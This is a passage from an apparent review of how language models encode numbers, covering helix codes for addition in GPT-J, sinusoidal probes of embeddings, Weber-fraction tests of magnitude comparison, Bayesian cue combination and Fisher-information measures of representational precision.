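Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of two numbers below 100 in three models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the sums correctly, respectively. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, whose internal layers are simpler to analyse.

Their main test was a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the hidden state at a′ with the state the helix predicts for a. They then measured how much this raised the logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) for the answer a + b. Patching in the real hidden state for a shows how large the effect can be. As a baseline, they used the first nine principal components of the real state, which do not depend on any assumption about circles. The table gives the largest effect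 at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 percent of the effect of the real state. The circles accounted for most of this, since dropping the linear coordinate only lowered the effect from 7.21 to 6.83. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix reached 3.09, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix also beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80 percent of the numbers and patched in the rest. It had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Deleting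 the helix's directions from the hidden states harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

On the last three tasks in the table, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the states must hold information about numbers that the model uses but the helix leaves out. There is a small gap even on x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat a.

Circles suit addition because adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 37 sits at 252 degrees and 25 at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 after a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds this way. In their account, some parts of the network copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position, middle layers combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.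 But they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for a + b fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, which may use other methods too.

GPT-J's errors fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly ten too low in 46 percent of cases and exactly ten too high in 28 percent, so the last digit was usually right. Adding along a straight line would produce different errors, and many more of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number states. The line explained 99.7 percent of the variance, but adding positions on it gave the right sum less than 20 percent of the time for answers up to 100.

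More recent work finds the same circles in problems that don't look like addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in its middle layers and later converts 14 to February, even though it also represents months on a circle of twelve that it could rotate by six steps. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on ordinary sums, then used them to set a different sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers changed to match, but only when the circles were enlarged tenfold, which suggests that the model also relies on other information. When they copied the relevant part of a months question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 but sometimes answered 114. They suspect that the copied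 state contained no hundreds digit, because sums of months never need one.

### Reading exact values from embeddings and later layers

Zhu and colleagues' linear probes rarely recovered exact values, which could mean that the models' codes are imprecise or that the probes were unsuitable. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue for the second explanation. They examined input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. A model has only one embedding for each number from 0 to 999, so the probe has to identify numbers for which it has seen no example. It does so by scoring every candidate n:

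score(n) = (W₂ × s(n)) · (W₁ × h)

Here h is the embedding, s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies, and W₁ and W₂ are learned. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Because s(n) is defined for every number, a pattern learned from some numbers extends to the rest.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect in most models and consistently better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the embeddings. The clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little wave-like regularity and gave poor results with the sinusoidal probe. The model still got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require sinusoidal embeddings. Its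 later layers might still build a sinusoidal code.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined later layers but left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it did not settle the case of OLMo 2 32B. The team took numbers from recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems, and used probes to read them from every layer of six models. Their new probe learns the frequency of each wave instead of choosing from a fixed list. Sinusoidal probes were more than 80 percent accurate at nearly every layer on numbers absent from training, and more than 90 percent accurate at most layers. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers. Probes trained on all layers but one scored close to 100 percent on the omitted layer, unless that was the first or last.

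The choice of text mattered, much as Bassi and Tomar's results on web text would suggest. Probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but not the other way around. Longer numbers were also harder to decode. From the last token of a number that spans several tokens, the probe recovered the preceding token with 99 percent accuracy in a small Llama model, but it almost never recovered the fifth token back.

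Both papers connect imprecise codes with arithmetic errors. Kadlčík and colleagues counted how many of a model's errors involved a number that the probe misread. For addition, the share was 21 to 41 percent in three OLMo 2 models and 1 to 8 percent in three Llama 3 models. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the problems contained misread numbers. We can calculate this for Llama 3 1B, because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. In this model, the link appears in addition but not in subtraction. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so about 0.4 percent of them contained the number 4, compared with 4.6 percent of the errors. In subtraction, about 0.6 percent of the problems and 0.4 percent of the errors contained a misread number.

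Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the sinusoidal pattern. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 percent, which is small but direct evidence. Štefánik and colleagues took problems the model had got wrong and shifted its hidden states towards the sinusoidal code for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. Because the experimenters supplied the right answer, the result shows that later layers can use the code, but it doesn't show that a poor code caused the original mistakes.

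Many studies look for periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues show that a peak at some period does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the corresponding remainder from the embeddings. The frequencies of numbers in text have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even without a network. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could read the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. In all eight pretrained models tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. In DeepSeek-V3, they could also read most remainders after division by 7 and 9, for which accuracy was near chance in most of the smaller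 models.

### A coarse scale and a fine code together

Levy and Geva present the digit code as an alternative to a code for the number's value, though they accept that a model may hold several representations at once. Circles alone would not produce logarithmic distances. On the hundreds circle, 900 is as close to 100 as 300 is, because 9 is two steps from 1 when counting through 0. A probe could not read the last digit of 947 from a coarse logarithmic scale. A hidden state with thousands of coordinates can hold both kinds of code.

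Suppose a state holds 10 × log₁₀ n on one axis and two circles of radius 1, with periods 10 and 100, in separate directions. The squared distances along perpendicular directions add up:

d² = [10 log₁₀(a/b)]² + 4 sin²(π(a − b)/10) + 4 sin²(π(a − b)/100)

Each circle adds at most 4 to the squared distance. Two numbers that differ by a factor of ten are 10 apart on the logarithmic axis and at most 10.4 apart overall, so a table of distances over a wide range would look almost purely logarithmic.

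The circles matter much more for telling close numbers apart. On the logarithmic axis, 370 and 371 are only 0.01 apart. If every coordinate had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, decoding from that axis alone would confuse them nearly half the time. On the circle of period 10 they are 0.62 apart, about six times the noise. The circle of period 100 separates 370 from 380 by the same amount, and the logarithmic axis puts 370 and 470 about 1.04 apart. The exact number can therefore be recovered by using the logarithmic axis for the hundreds digit and the circles for the other two.

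Real models show signs of both codes. Cacioli found logarithmic distances in versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and Levy and Geva could read decimal digits from versions of the same two models. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the distance between the representations of two numbers below 100 grew overall with their difference, though less than proportionally, and also rose and fell with a period of ten. The circles with longer periods were generally larger, so coarse differences affected the distance more. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a number encoder deliberately built to combine the two codes by adding a logarithmic term to circles whose periods are powers of ten.

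The two codes coexist usefully only if they occupy sufficiently separate directions. Fu and colleagues construct a counterexample in which every number has a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten clusters, one for each last digit. With B = 31, the coarse term spreads the numbers with each last digit over the whole line, and no linear probe can beat chance by more than about one percentage point. The Fourier peak at period 10 is the same in both cases. This problem mostly doesn't arise in GPT-J, because the parts of its fitted helix are roughly perpendicular. The exception is the linear coordinate, which overlaps with one coordinate of the circle of period 100.

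The planned search for a periodic code never took place, so Cacioli's results do not count against one. A logarithmic fit explained at most 88 percent of the variance in Llama's distances between numbers, which leaves room for a smaller periodic component. A proper test would use numbers such as 37, 38 and 47 instead of mostly multiples of ten, and check whether the residuals from the logarithmic fit repeat every ten.

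## Discrimination thresholds: how large a difference a model can report

A code with both a logarithmic axis and digit circles would let a decoder separate 370 from 371. The model might still be unable to report which is larger, because the information may not affect its answer. Psychologists use discrimination thresholds to measure what a person can report, and their procedure works on a language model with a few changes.

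### From answers to a threshold

The experimenter writes pairs of quantities at fixed ratios, such as 100 and 105 (a ratio of 1.05) or 100 and 300 (a ratio of 3), and asks the model which is larger. The experimenter tests each ratio at several sizes because Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for 20 and 24 as for 500 and 600.

People who judge the same pair many times sometimes change their answers, but a language model that always picks its most probable answer does not, so repeating a question to it adds no information. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses many different items at each level of difficulty. In one task, a model sees two circles and picks the larger one. The circles shift slightly from picture to picture while the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. These irrelevant shifts make the model's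 answers vary, as sensory noise does in people.

The experimenter can also read how strongly the model prefers one answer, from the log-probabilities of the labels "A" and "B":

L = log p(A) − log p(B)

Suppose the larger number adds evidence e to its own label, and the model favours the label A by a constant amount β. If the larger number is listed as A, then L₁ = e + β. With the order reversed, L₂ = −e + β. The two orders together give both unknowns:

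e = (L₁ − L₂) / 2 and β = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 in the first order and 0.6 in the second (and B the rest), the two values of L are 2.20 and 0.41. The evidence is then 0.90 and the bias is 1.30. This model answers "A" both times and scores 50 percent, although it has some information about which number is larger. Without the bias, it would give the right answer a probability of 0.71.

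Kumaran and colleagues averaged over both assignments of letters in this way in some of their tasks. Swapping letters removes a preference for a letter but not for a meaning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads text and images, was still biased towards "yes". In the circle task, where the answers were the words ABOVE and BELOW, its fitted curve implied that it would choose BELOW only about 12.5 percent of the time for circles of equal size.

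The last step is to fit a psychometric function to the model's choices. In a text-only task from the same study, Qwen had to say which of two cities has more people, for 50,000 pairs, and was right 61.8 percent of the time. Plotted against the base-2 logarithm of the population ratio A/B, its choices followed a logistic curve with a slope of 0.90 and a midpoint of −0.79. It was therefore equally likely to choose either city when city A had about 58 percent of city B's population. For it to choose A 75 percent of the time, the ratio had to rise from there by 1.10 / 0.90 = 1.22 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. That threshold is very high, but the model had to recall the populations first, so the result shows little about how well it compares two numbers given in the prompt.

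Thresholds also depend on the question and the convention. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) fits a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers when a model has to say whether it can detect a pattern:

P(yes) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β]

Here c is the contrast, β now sets the steepness of the curve, and α is the contrast at which the model says "yes" 63 percent of the time. A model biased toward saying "yes" will get a low threshold on this test regardless of what it can detect. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) avoids this problem by having an image model choose which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The threshold is then the difference in correlation at which 75 percent of choices are correct, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

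### Distance, size and ratio effects

People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart (the distance effect) and, at a fixed distance, when the numbers are smaller (the size effect). People also respond faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises (the ratio effect).

A logarithmic scale with constant noise would produce all three effects. An evenly spaced scale with constant noise would also produce the distance effect, but not the size effect, so a distance effect alone is not evidence of compression.

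In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, an early study of these effects in language models, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) took the hidden states of the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words, from six models with roughly 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They did not ask the models to compare the numbers, but assumed that a comparison would take longer the more similar the two hidden states were. On this assumption, a straight line explained 95 percent of the variance for the distance effect and 65 percent for the size effect (84 percent when the numbers were digits). A falling exponential curve explained 79 percent for the ratio effect.

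These percentages are inflated because Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities before fitting. For the size effect, they averaged all pairs with the same smaller number. The number 1 is paired with 2 through 9, at an average distance of 4.5, while 8 is paired only with 9, at a distance of 1. Even if the numbers were evenly spaced and similarity fell steadily with distance, the averages would lie on a perfect straight line and look like a size effect. When the researchers arranged the numbers on a single line according to their similarities, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the numbers' logarithms, and 2 and 9 were the furthest out of place.

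*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how confident GPT-3 was in its answers. Confidence generally rose with the distance between the two items when the model compared the sizes of animals or numbers, but not when it compared the order of months or letters. Adding the word "hundred" to the numbers also raised confidence. Three hundred and five hundred have the same ratio as three and five, so a model that relied only on ratios would have been equally confident in both cases.

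### The accuracy of an observer with a noisy logarithmic scale

To judge whether a model's accuracy fits Weber's law, one needs to know what the law predicts at each ratio. Suppose an observer represents a number n as ln n plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of w, and picks whichever number has the larger internal value. For the numbers a and r × a, the difference between the internal values has a mean of ln r. The noise on the two numbers adds up to a standard deviation of √(w² + w²) = √2 × w. The observer is right whenever the difference is positive, so

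P(correct) = Φ(ln r / (√2 × w))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size a has dropped out, which is Weber's law. With w = 0.20, the observer is right about 57 percent of the time at a ratio of 1.05, 74 percent at 1.2 and nearly 100 percent at 3. It reaches 75 percent at a ratio of 1.21, so w is almost the same number as a Weber fraction defined by 75 percent correct.

The formula assumes that the noise is the same for all numbers. In the Llama and Mistral models that Cacioli examined, the hidden states for larger numbers varied less from sentence to sentence. If that variation limited the models' answers, the models would do somewhat better on large numbers than on small ones at the same ratio. But variation across five fixed sentences is only a stand-in for noise.

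### Weber fractions for Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Cacioli ran a forced-choice test on the same models whose distances between numbers look logarithmic. Most of the evidence came from pairs of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", chosen to keep the models from comparing digits. The 1,500 pairs covered five baseline sizes and six ratios between 1.05 and 3, with 50 pairs for each combination. The prompts in the registered plan produced 50 percent accuracy and a strong preference for one position, so Cacioli added the labels A and B and used each model's chat format.

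| Model | Correct, all ratios | Weber fraction | 95 percent interval | Correct on digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | none reported | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | 99.9% |

Cacioli describes the figures for Llama and Qwen as within the human range, given in the study as 0.10 to 0.25. Llama's accuracy at individual ratios, which was 75.2 percent at a ratio of 1.05 and 89.2 percent at a ratio of 3, does not fit that description. The table below compares these results with the derived observer.

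| Ratio | Observer, w = 0.05 | Observer, w = 0.20 | Observer, w = 0.63 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 75% | 57% | 52% | 75.2% |
| 1.2 | over 99% | 74% | 58% | – |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 89.2% |

An observer with w = 0.20 does much worse than Llama on the hard pairs and much better on the easy ones. Matching Llama takes a w of 0.05 at a ratio of 1.05 and a w of 0.63 at a ratio of 3, about twelve times as much noise. Llama's overall accuracy was 78.5 percent, and each ratio had the same number of pairs, so it averaged 76.7 percent at the four ratios between 1.05 and 3. Most of the improvement therefore came at or near the largest ratio, which makes the curve even flatter than its two ends suggest.

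It is also unclear where the figure of 0.20 comes from, because Cacioli gives no formula and describes the fraction only as "position-corrected". If the threshold is the difference at which 75 percent of answers are right, Llama had already passed it at a ratio of 1.05, and its Weber fraction would be at most about 0.05. The correction for position probably doesn't explain the gap. Always choosing the same position scored 50 percent, so the pairs were evidently balanced. In a balanced test a position preference lowers accuracy, so correcting for it should make the fraction smaller. Cacioli attributes the wide interval to the small number of baselines, which suggests that the fraction was estimated separately for each baseline and the estimates were then combined. The curve is so flat that a single number fitted to it depends heavily on the fitting method.

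The flatness suggests that the errors have little to do with how close the two numbers are. Llama missed more than one in ten pairs in which one quantity was three times the other, yet almost never got a pair of digits wrong. A noisy magnitude scale would cause few errors at a ratio of 3 unless it also caused many more at 1.05. Llama may instead have misread some of the expressions or failed to turn them into numbers.

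The comparison with people is also weak because human Weber fractions for number usually come from arrays of dots that people see too briefly to count. An adult with time to read "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" would rarely get the comparison wrong. A fair comparison needs the same task and the same analysis for people and models. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* comes closer to this, because it refits the raw answers of human participants with the curve and the 75 percent criterion it uses for the model. The interval around Llama's "human-range" figure runs from far below the human range to well above it, and the point estimate describes neither end of the curve.

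The narrower claim that accuracy depends on ratio has better support. Cacioli fitted the answers once with the logarithm of the ratio as the predictor and once with the absolute difference, and compared the deviance, a measure of misfit. The ratio fitted better by 7.51 for Llama and 10.47 for Qwen, while the absolute difference fitted better by 12.07 for Mistral. The reported p-values of .006 and .001 match the test for adding one predictor to a model. That test isn't valid here, because adding a predictor can never make the fit worse, and the reversal for Mistral means these must be two rival models. The differences still favour ratio in two of the three language models, but they don't show that performance at a given ratio is the same for small and large numbers, as Weber's law requires. The registered plan included a formal test of this, which Cacioli did not run, but it also accepted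 a Weber fraction in the human range as sufficient.

Qwen gave the most confident answers of the three models, but its accuracy still depended on the ratio, so a ratio effect does not require hesitant answers. Qwen and Llama were both nearly perfect on digits, so their thresholds there must be very small. By contrast, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports that comparing a probe's estimates of two numbers becomes unreliable when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two. A threshold measured on a probe's output can therefore be much larger than the model's own.

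Mistral scored 50 percent on pairs of digits because it always chose the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral lacks a working readout for comparing numbers and that the format did not cause the failure. But in the study's patching experiment, which used differently prepared questions about digits, Llama and Mistral were both right at least 97.6 percent of the time. Mistral also scored 86.3 percent, with a ratio effect, when a short passage mentioned the two quantities. The failure therefore seems specific to one form of the question. The log-probabilities for both orders of each pair might have revealed information that was not visible in the choices.

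### Durations, distances and mixed units

Llama and Mistral performed at chance when Cacioli asked them to compare durations (47.9 and 47.1 percent) and distances (49.7 and 50.0 percent), although their hidden states for these quantities were spaced roughly logarithmically. Cacioli presents this as orderly geometry that the models cannot use. However, the questions mixed units, such as one year and 200 days, so a model that can compare magnitudes could still fail because it cannot convert units.

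Cacioli's registered plan was to repeat the tests with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if equal quantities in different units had dissimilar hidden states. They did, but Cacioli did not run the follow-up, reasoning that chance performance had already shown the models to be incapable "regardless of format". Tests in mixed units cannot show that, so it remains unknown whether either model can compare two durations in seconds.

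Other models can compare quantities in mixed units, at least when the difference is large. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had to answer with the quantity itself instead of a letter. The researchers measured the difficulty of each pair by the logarithm of its true ratio:

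margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the written numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. With base-10 logarithms and metres as the common unit, 110 cm and 1.2 m have a margin of −0.04, which means the second length is slightly larger. Accuracy was high for large margins in either direction and fell sharply as the margin approached zero.

A noisy magnitude scale would produce that shape, but Sasaki and colleagues found a different pattern in the errors when they tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the true margin explained 69 percent of the variance in preference over all pairs, but only 2 percent among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. For these close pairs, two crude cues explained 76 percent: which written number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues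 conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, since 110 is the larger number and the metre is the larger unit, and the model's answer depends on which cue carries more weight. A fitted threshold would therefore summarise this model's accuracy well enough, but it would not measure the noise on an internal scale of length.

### Estimating magnitudes and combining cues

A forced choice shows whether a model can order two quantities. Asking it to estimate a quantity also reveals systematic errors in the values it gives. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models four estimation tasks: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both. The models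 were from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. Prompts included the earlier questions from the same session and the model's answers to them.

People's estimates in such tasks drift towards the middle of the range they have seen, so they overestimate small values and underestimate large ones. Some of the models showed the same regression to the mean. It is a sensible response to uncertainty, because an extreme measurement is more likely to be partly an error. A Bayesian observer combines the measurement x with the average μ of the values it expects:

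estimate = [τₓ / (τₓ + τₚ)] × x + [τₚ / (τₓ + τₚ)] × μ

The precision τₓ is one divided by the variance of the measurement, and τₚ is one divided by the variance of the expected values. Suppose that expected values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then τₓ is 100 and τₚ is 25, so the measurement gets a weight of 0.8. The observer reports 0.74 for a measurement of 0.8, and 0.26 for a measurement of 0.2. The estimates stay in the same order as the measurements, so estimates can be biased without becoming harder to discriminate.

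This formula is a straight line in x, and a model that simply pulled every answer towards the middle would follow the same line. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the weight on prior expectations rose when it should, for example when they blurred the images or supplied a longer history. For each of five such changes, they scored only the direction in which the weight moved. GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick had the highest totals, at 11.9 and 10.9 out of 15. The scoring was fairly lenient, because an unchanged weight counted as a pass and one of the changes was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer.

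The tasks with both text and image test a second rule. When two independent, unbiased estimates have different errors, the best weighted average gives each a weight in proportion to one over its variance:

weight on text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

Suppose the estimate from the text is 0.60 with an error of 0.05, and the estimate from the image is 0.72 with an error of 0.10. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.624. Its error is 0.045, slightly less than for the text alone. A plain average would give 0.66 with an error of 0.056, which is larger than for the text alone.

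GPT-5 Mini, one of the most accurate models overall, gave too much weight to the image in the maze task. Its error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If these figures stand in for the standard deviations, the image should get a weight of about 0.25 percent. Yet when the model received both, the image shifted its answers away from the nearly perfect estimate it could make from the text. The researchers credit its success with the text to its step-by-step reasoning, which, unusually among the models, they could reduce but not switch off.

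Llama-4 Maverick did better with text and image together than the inverse-variance rule would predict from its separate text and image estimates. The rule is optimal only among weighted averages, and only under its assumptions about the errors. A model that receives both inputs could, for instance, use the text to resolve what is unclear in the image instead of averaging two separate estimates. A flexible nonlinear method also predicted Maverick's combined answers from its separate ones better than any weighted average did.

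Ma and colleagues call their set of tasks BayesBench. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use the same name for an unrelated benchmark that tests how models update their beliefs over a conversation, for example about the bias of a coin as they see more flips. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

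## Representational precision: slope, noise and Fisher information

A threshold measured from a model's answers depends on the model's hidden states and on how the model turns them into an answer. Llama's flat accuracy curve, for example, may come from misread expressions rather than from an imprecise representation of number. Researchers can study the representation separately by estimating the smallest change in a quantity that an ideal decoder could detect from the hidden states. This depends on how far the hidden states move when the quantity changes and how much they vary for other reasons.

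### From slope and noise to a threshold

Suppose one coordinate responds to a stimulus s with an average value f(s) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the stimulus grows by a small amount δ, the average response moves by about |f′(s)| × δ, where f′(s) is the slope of f at s. Dividing this movement by the noise gives the sensitivity:

d′ = |f′(s)| × δ / σ

The threshold is the δ at which d′ reaches 1, which in a forced choice means 76 percent correct:

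threshold ≈ σ / |f′(s)|

Fisher information is the squared ratio of slope to noise, so the threshold is one over its square root:

J(s) = |f′(s)|² / σ²

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe this threshold as a lower bound for any decoder. A decoder's threshold can be higher, for instance if it reads the wrong coordinate.

Weber's law follows from a logarithmic response with constant noise. If f(s) = a × log s, the slope is a/s, so the threshold is (σ/a) × s. The Weber fraction is therefore σ/a, which is 0.2 when a = 10 and σ = 2.

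The rival explanation of Weber's law is an evenly spaced scale with noise proportional to s. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a transformation that makes uneven noise constant by dividing each small step in the response by the size of the noise at that point. Applied to the evenly spaced scale, it produces a logarithmic scale with constant noise, so the two accounts describe nearly the same code in different units. *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, a study of decisions in rats, describes both as possible explanations of how animals estimate time and number, but its data could not distinguish them. The two accounts also predict similar accuracy when people compare numbers, but *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* reports that the evenly spaced version fails when it must also fit response times.

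If the coordinates of a hidden state have independent and equally large noise, their squared slopes add up, and a small component can dominate the precision. This happens in the earlier example of a code with a logarithmic axis and two digit circles, if each coordinate has noise of 0.1. At n = 370 the logarithmic axis has a slope of 0.012, which alone would give a threshold of 8.5. The circle of period 10 has a slope of 0.63 everywhere and lowers the threshold to 0.16. From about n = 30 upwards the threshold hardly changes, so this code would violate Weber's law even though its distances over a wide range look logarithmic.

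Fisher information measures only how well a value can be distinguished from values very close to it. If a network represented numbers only on a circle of period 10, Fisher information would still be high at 370, even though 370 and 380 would be at the same point. Calculating it also requires a slope, but there are no whole numbers between 370 and 371, so researchers use the distance between the representations of neighbouring numbers instead.

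### Tests of sensitivity in image networks

An image has thousands of pixel values, so the slope becomes a matrix (the Jacobian) that relates every response to every pixel. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, turned this into a test of whether a network is sensitive to the same changes as people. They assumed that all the network's responses have independent Gaussian noise of the same size, which makes the Fisher information a matrix as well:

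J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

Each eigenvector of J is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. The predicted threshold for seeing the pattern is proportional to 1/√λ. If one eigenvalue is 100 times another, people should notice its pattern at a tenth of the amplitude needed for the other.

Berardino and colleagues used six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, to predict the most and least noticeable patterns that could be added to six photographs. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a pattern and picked the more distorted version. The larger the gap between their thresholds for the two patterns, the better the layer matched human vision. Early layers matched it better than later ones. The patterns predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see when they came from later layers, but in general so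 were those predicted to be least noticeable.

They also compared models fitted to people's ratings of distorted images. On ratings held out from training, a conventional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of .86, and a 12-parameter model of an early stage of the visual system reached .82. But when 19 people viewed patterns computed from each model, the small model predicted their sensitivity much better, a difference that had not shown up in the tests on ordinary images.

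More recent work uses the same mathematics to compare networks with each other. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, argue that two networks can arrange a set of images alike and still differ in which small changes they respond to. They choose a family of small changes η, such as smooth deformations of an image, and calculate how well a decoder could detect each one:

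d′² = ηᵀ Jacobianᵀ Σ⁻¹ Jacobian η

Here Σ describes how large the noise is in each direction and how it is correlated between coordinates. Averaging the middle matrix over many stimuli gives a summary of the network's sensitivity, and the score compares two such summaries.

As a check, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to match corresponding layers in small networks trained independently. Using their score, they identified the right layer 93.8 percent of the time at best, compared with 94.4 percent using a standard measure that compares activations directly. The score was more informative about training methods. They used the difference between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images to build image deformations that separated the two groups on new images and new networks. Deformations built the same way separated some pairs of resistant networks only weakly.

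Their most useful result about precision comes from recordings of mouse visual cortex. The mice saw each of 120 striped patterns several times, so the researchers could measure how much the neurons' responses to the same pattern varied. They then used the sensitivity summary from one animal to identify the same brain area in another, choosing among six areas, where chance was 16.7 percent. They were correct 45.8 percent of the time when the summary included the measured noise and 22.2 percent when it used slopes alone, so the noise carried much of the information in this dataset. Comparing activations gave 28.8 percent, although it did about as well as the noise-aware summary at identifying the depth of a recording within one area.

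### What counts as noise in a language model

A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same stripes, but a trained language model computes the same hidden states every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If we ignore those differences, its noise is zero and its Fisher information, taken literally, is infinite wherever the slope isn't zero. The experimenter therefore has to decide what counts as noise, and the measured precision depends on that decision.

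One option is to add noise. Berardino and colleagues assumed it in the formula, while Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023), in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, built it into their networks, with a variance that grew with each unit's activity. The result depends on the form of the noise. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold rises 100-fold between 10 and 1,000 if the noise is constant, and 173-fold if its variance equals the response, as in a common model of nerve cells. The size of the noise is also arbitrary. Doubling every activation in a layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's output unchanged, but with fixed added noise it quadruples the Fisher information. This definition is therefore safe only for comparisons within one layer.

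Another option is to vary the context and treat the resulting changes in the hidden state as noise. The advantage is that this uses variation found in the model's ordinary inputs. But the variation is systematic, and a later layer with access to the rest of the sentence might correct for it. If a sentence shifts the states of all numbers by the same amount, the shift doesn't affect a comparison between two numbers in that sentence. The direction of the variation also matters, because a state that varies by 5 units along an axis for grammar and by 0.1 along the axis for number has a large total spread but still encodes number precisely.

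Sampling is the third source of variation, which enters at the output. Cacioli points out that the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, does not change the hidden states for a fixed input. Repeated sampling therefore measures the variability of the answers. Sampling affects the hidden states only when the model generates intermediate steps that become part of its input.

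### The precision gradient

In the study that found logarithmic distances between numbers, Cacioli also tested whether precision declines with magnitude. The measure was the inverse of the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring numbers:

precision = 1 / ‖h(next number) − h(n)‖

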